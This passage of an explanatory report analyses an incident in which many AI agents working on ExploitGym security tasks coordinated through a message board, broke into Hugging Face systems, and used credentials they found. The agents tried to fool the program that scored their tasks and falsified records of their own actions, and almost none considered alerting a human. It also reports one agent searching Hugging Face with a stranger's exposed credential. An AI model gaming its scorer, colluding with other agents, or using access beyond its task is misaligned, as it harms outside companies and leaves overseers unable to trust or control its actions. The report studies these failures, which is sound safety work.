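Before the attack, agents used the board mostly for collective projects to fool the program that would score the tasks. Agents built easier versions of the programs they had to break into, tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and set up scripts to report how the scorer worked. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams, and a few of these teams looked for the intended solution.

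A few agents held back for ethical reasons. One called the activity malicious and stayed away from it, and another continued but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

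Most of the agents that OpenAI started never appeared on the board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. The 90% figure covers only agents that had already joined a group of would-be cheaters, so it greatly overstates how likely an agent with one of these tasks was to attack a company.

The agents did not decide to end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

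### Whether the agents wanted answers or the scorer

Within hours of the board's start, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified weakness. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and list each agent's apparent reasons. An agent could have several.

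| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. In its technical report, OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since most agents had both reasons. But many agents were already confident that their task had no intended solution, so they had little use for an answer key. This favours the investigators' account.

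The counts are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them carefully, and because Sol, the model that produced them, had taken part in the attack. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

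On either account, the agents were still trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is true if those goals are the ones the designers had in mind. The agents mostly showed initiative in how they pursued a passing score, much as the simulated firms did when they agreed on prices in pursuit of profit.

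The attack was also unnecessary. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The agents had got the idea that there was such a scorer from the paper on ExploitGym, and new arrivals picked it up from the board. Hundreds of agents spent days acting on this false belief, and none of them seems to have tested it by submitting a flag and finding a way to report the result.

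Helping other agents comes closer to being a goal that agents have of their own. Agents freely shared discoveries that no longer mattered to their own tasks, and some tried experiments that could end their own run. One agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated over such an experiment but agreed after others urged it to.

But it had already concluded that its own chances were close to zero. Many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they were giving up little. The agent that invented one of these experiments set it up in its own run, decided the risk to its score was too high, and removed it minutes before submitting.

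Training may also explain this behavior. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. When it reviewed the training runs, it found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels instead, and that training had reinforced this. Some agents may also have treated a request on the board as an instruction, which would show less initiative than writing the request. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

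### What the messages added

With tens of thousands of agents at work, a few would probably have done something drastic even if they had never exchanged a word. A calculation with invented numbers shows what sharing can add. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each of N = 1,200 agents has a probability q = 0.001 of making any one of them. If the agents work separately, one agent has to make all three, and the probability that any agent succeeds is

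1 − (1 − q³)ᴺ ≈ 0.000001.

If they share everything, it is enough for somebody to make each discovery, and the probability is

(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)³ ≈ 0.34.

This exaggerates the difference, because an agent that makes the first discovery is probably better than average at making the next one. But even if such an agent had a 10% chance of making each of the other two discoveries, separate agents would succeed only about 1% of the time.

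In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found working login credentials and posted them, others reproduced the first break-in and extended it, and coordinators divided up the remaining work. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

This is clearest in the experiments on the scorer. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and its run had ended, so an agent working alone could never have seen the result. With the board, it could leave a script running that reported the result to the other agents.

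The benefit is less certain elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how hard most of the milestones were, or how much of the coordination was a distraction. By 13 July, the group of agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. Some discoveries also didn't depend on sharing, since at least three agents had apparently falsified the record of an action before another agent announced a method for doing so on the board.

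Agents also go beyond their tasks when they work alone. In May, an OpenAI agent in training couldn't find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face with a stranger's login credential it had found exposed online. The AISI agent that invented supporters for its code was apparently working alone too. However, an attack on the scale of the one in July probably did need messages from other agents.

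The investigation can't measure how much the messages changed the agents' behavior, because it has no comparison group. Nearly all its transcripts come from agents that used the board, and these agents differed from the rest before they read any messages. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. An unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents with more room to reason also took part more often, though they also had more time to find the board.

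The notebook agents had no goal they could fail at, and they never asked for more capabilities. The ExploitGym agents went looking for internet access and credentials, most often when they couldn't pass without them. An agent seems to have a strong reason to seek more capabilities when it is given a task it can't complete with what it has.

OpenAI could separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the tasks by rerunning the same tasks in a sealed simulation under three conditions: with a working board, with no board, and with a board where agents could see others cheating but learn nothing useful from them. If agents were more willing to attack in the third condition than with no board, the example of other agents would matter in addition to the information they share. The agent that continued because its peers were "doing it" suggests that their example might matter.

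### What safeguards and prompts change

Willison finds it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. But the five other models in AISI's test attacked none under the same conditions, in 44 runs in total. The true rate of attacks for these models could still be as high as about 7%, and some of them may have had very few runs, since AISI doesn't break the 44 down by model.

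OpenAI had also switched off its classifiers, and neither test reflects how customers normally use these models. Classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. The runs are better evidence of what the models try to do than of what they would achieve in ordinary use, since a classifier can block an action without making the model less inclined to attempt it.

A prompt can affect what the model attempts. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when OpenAI used the scaffold and system prompt from its products, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary and doesn't report the underlying rates. It changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the instruction to stay within bounds may account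 for only part of the drop.
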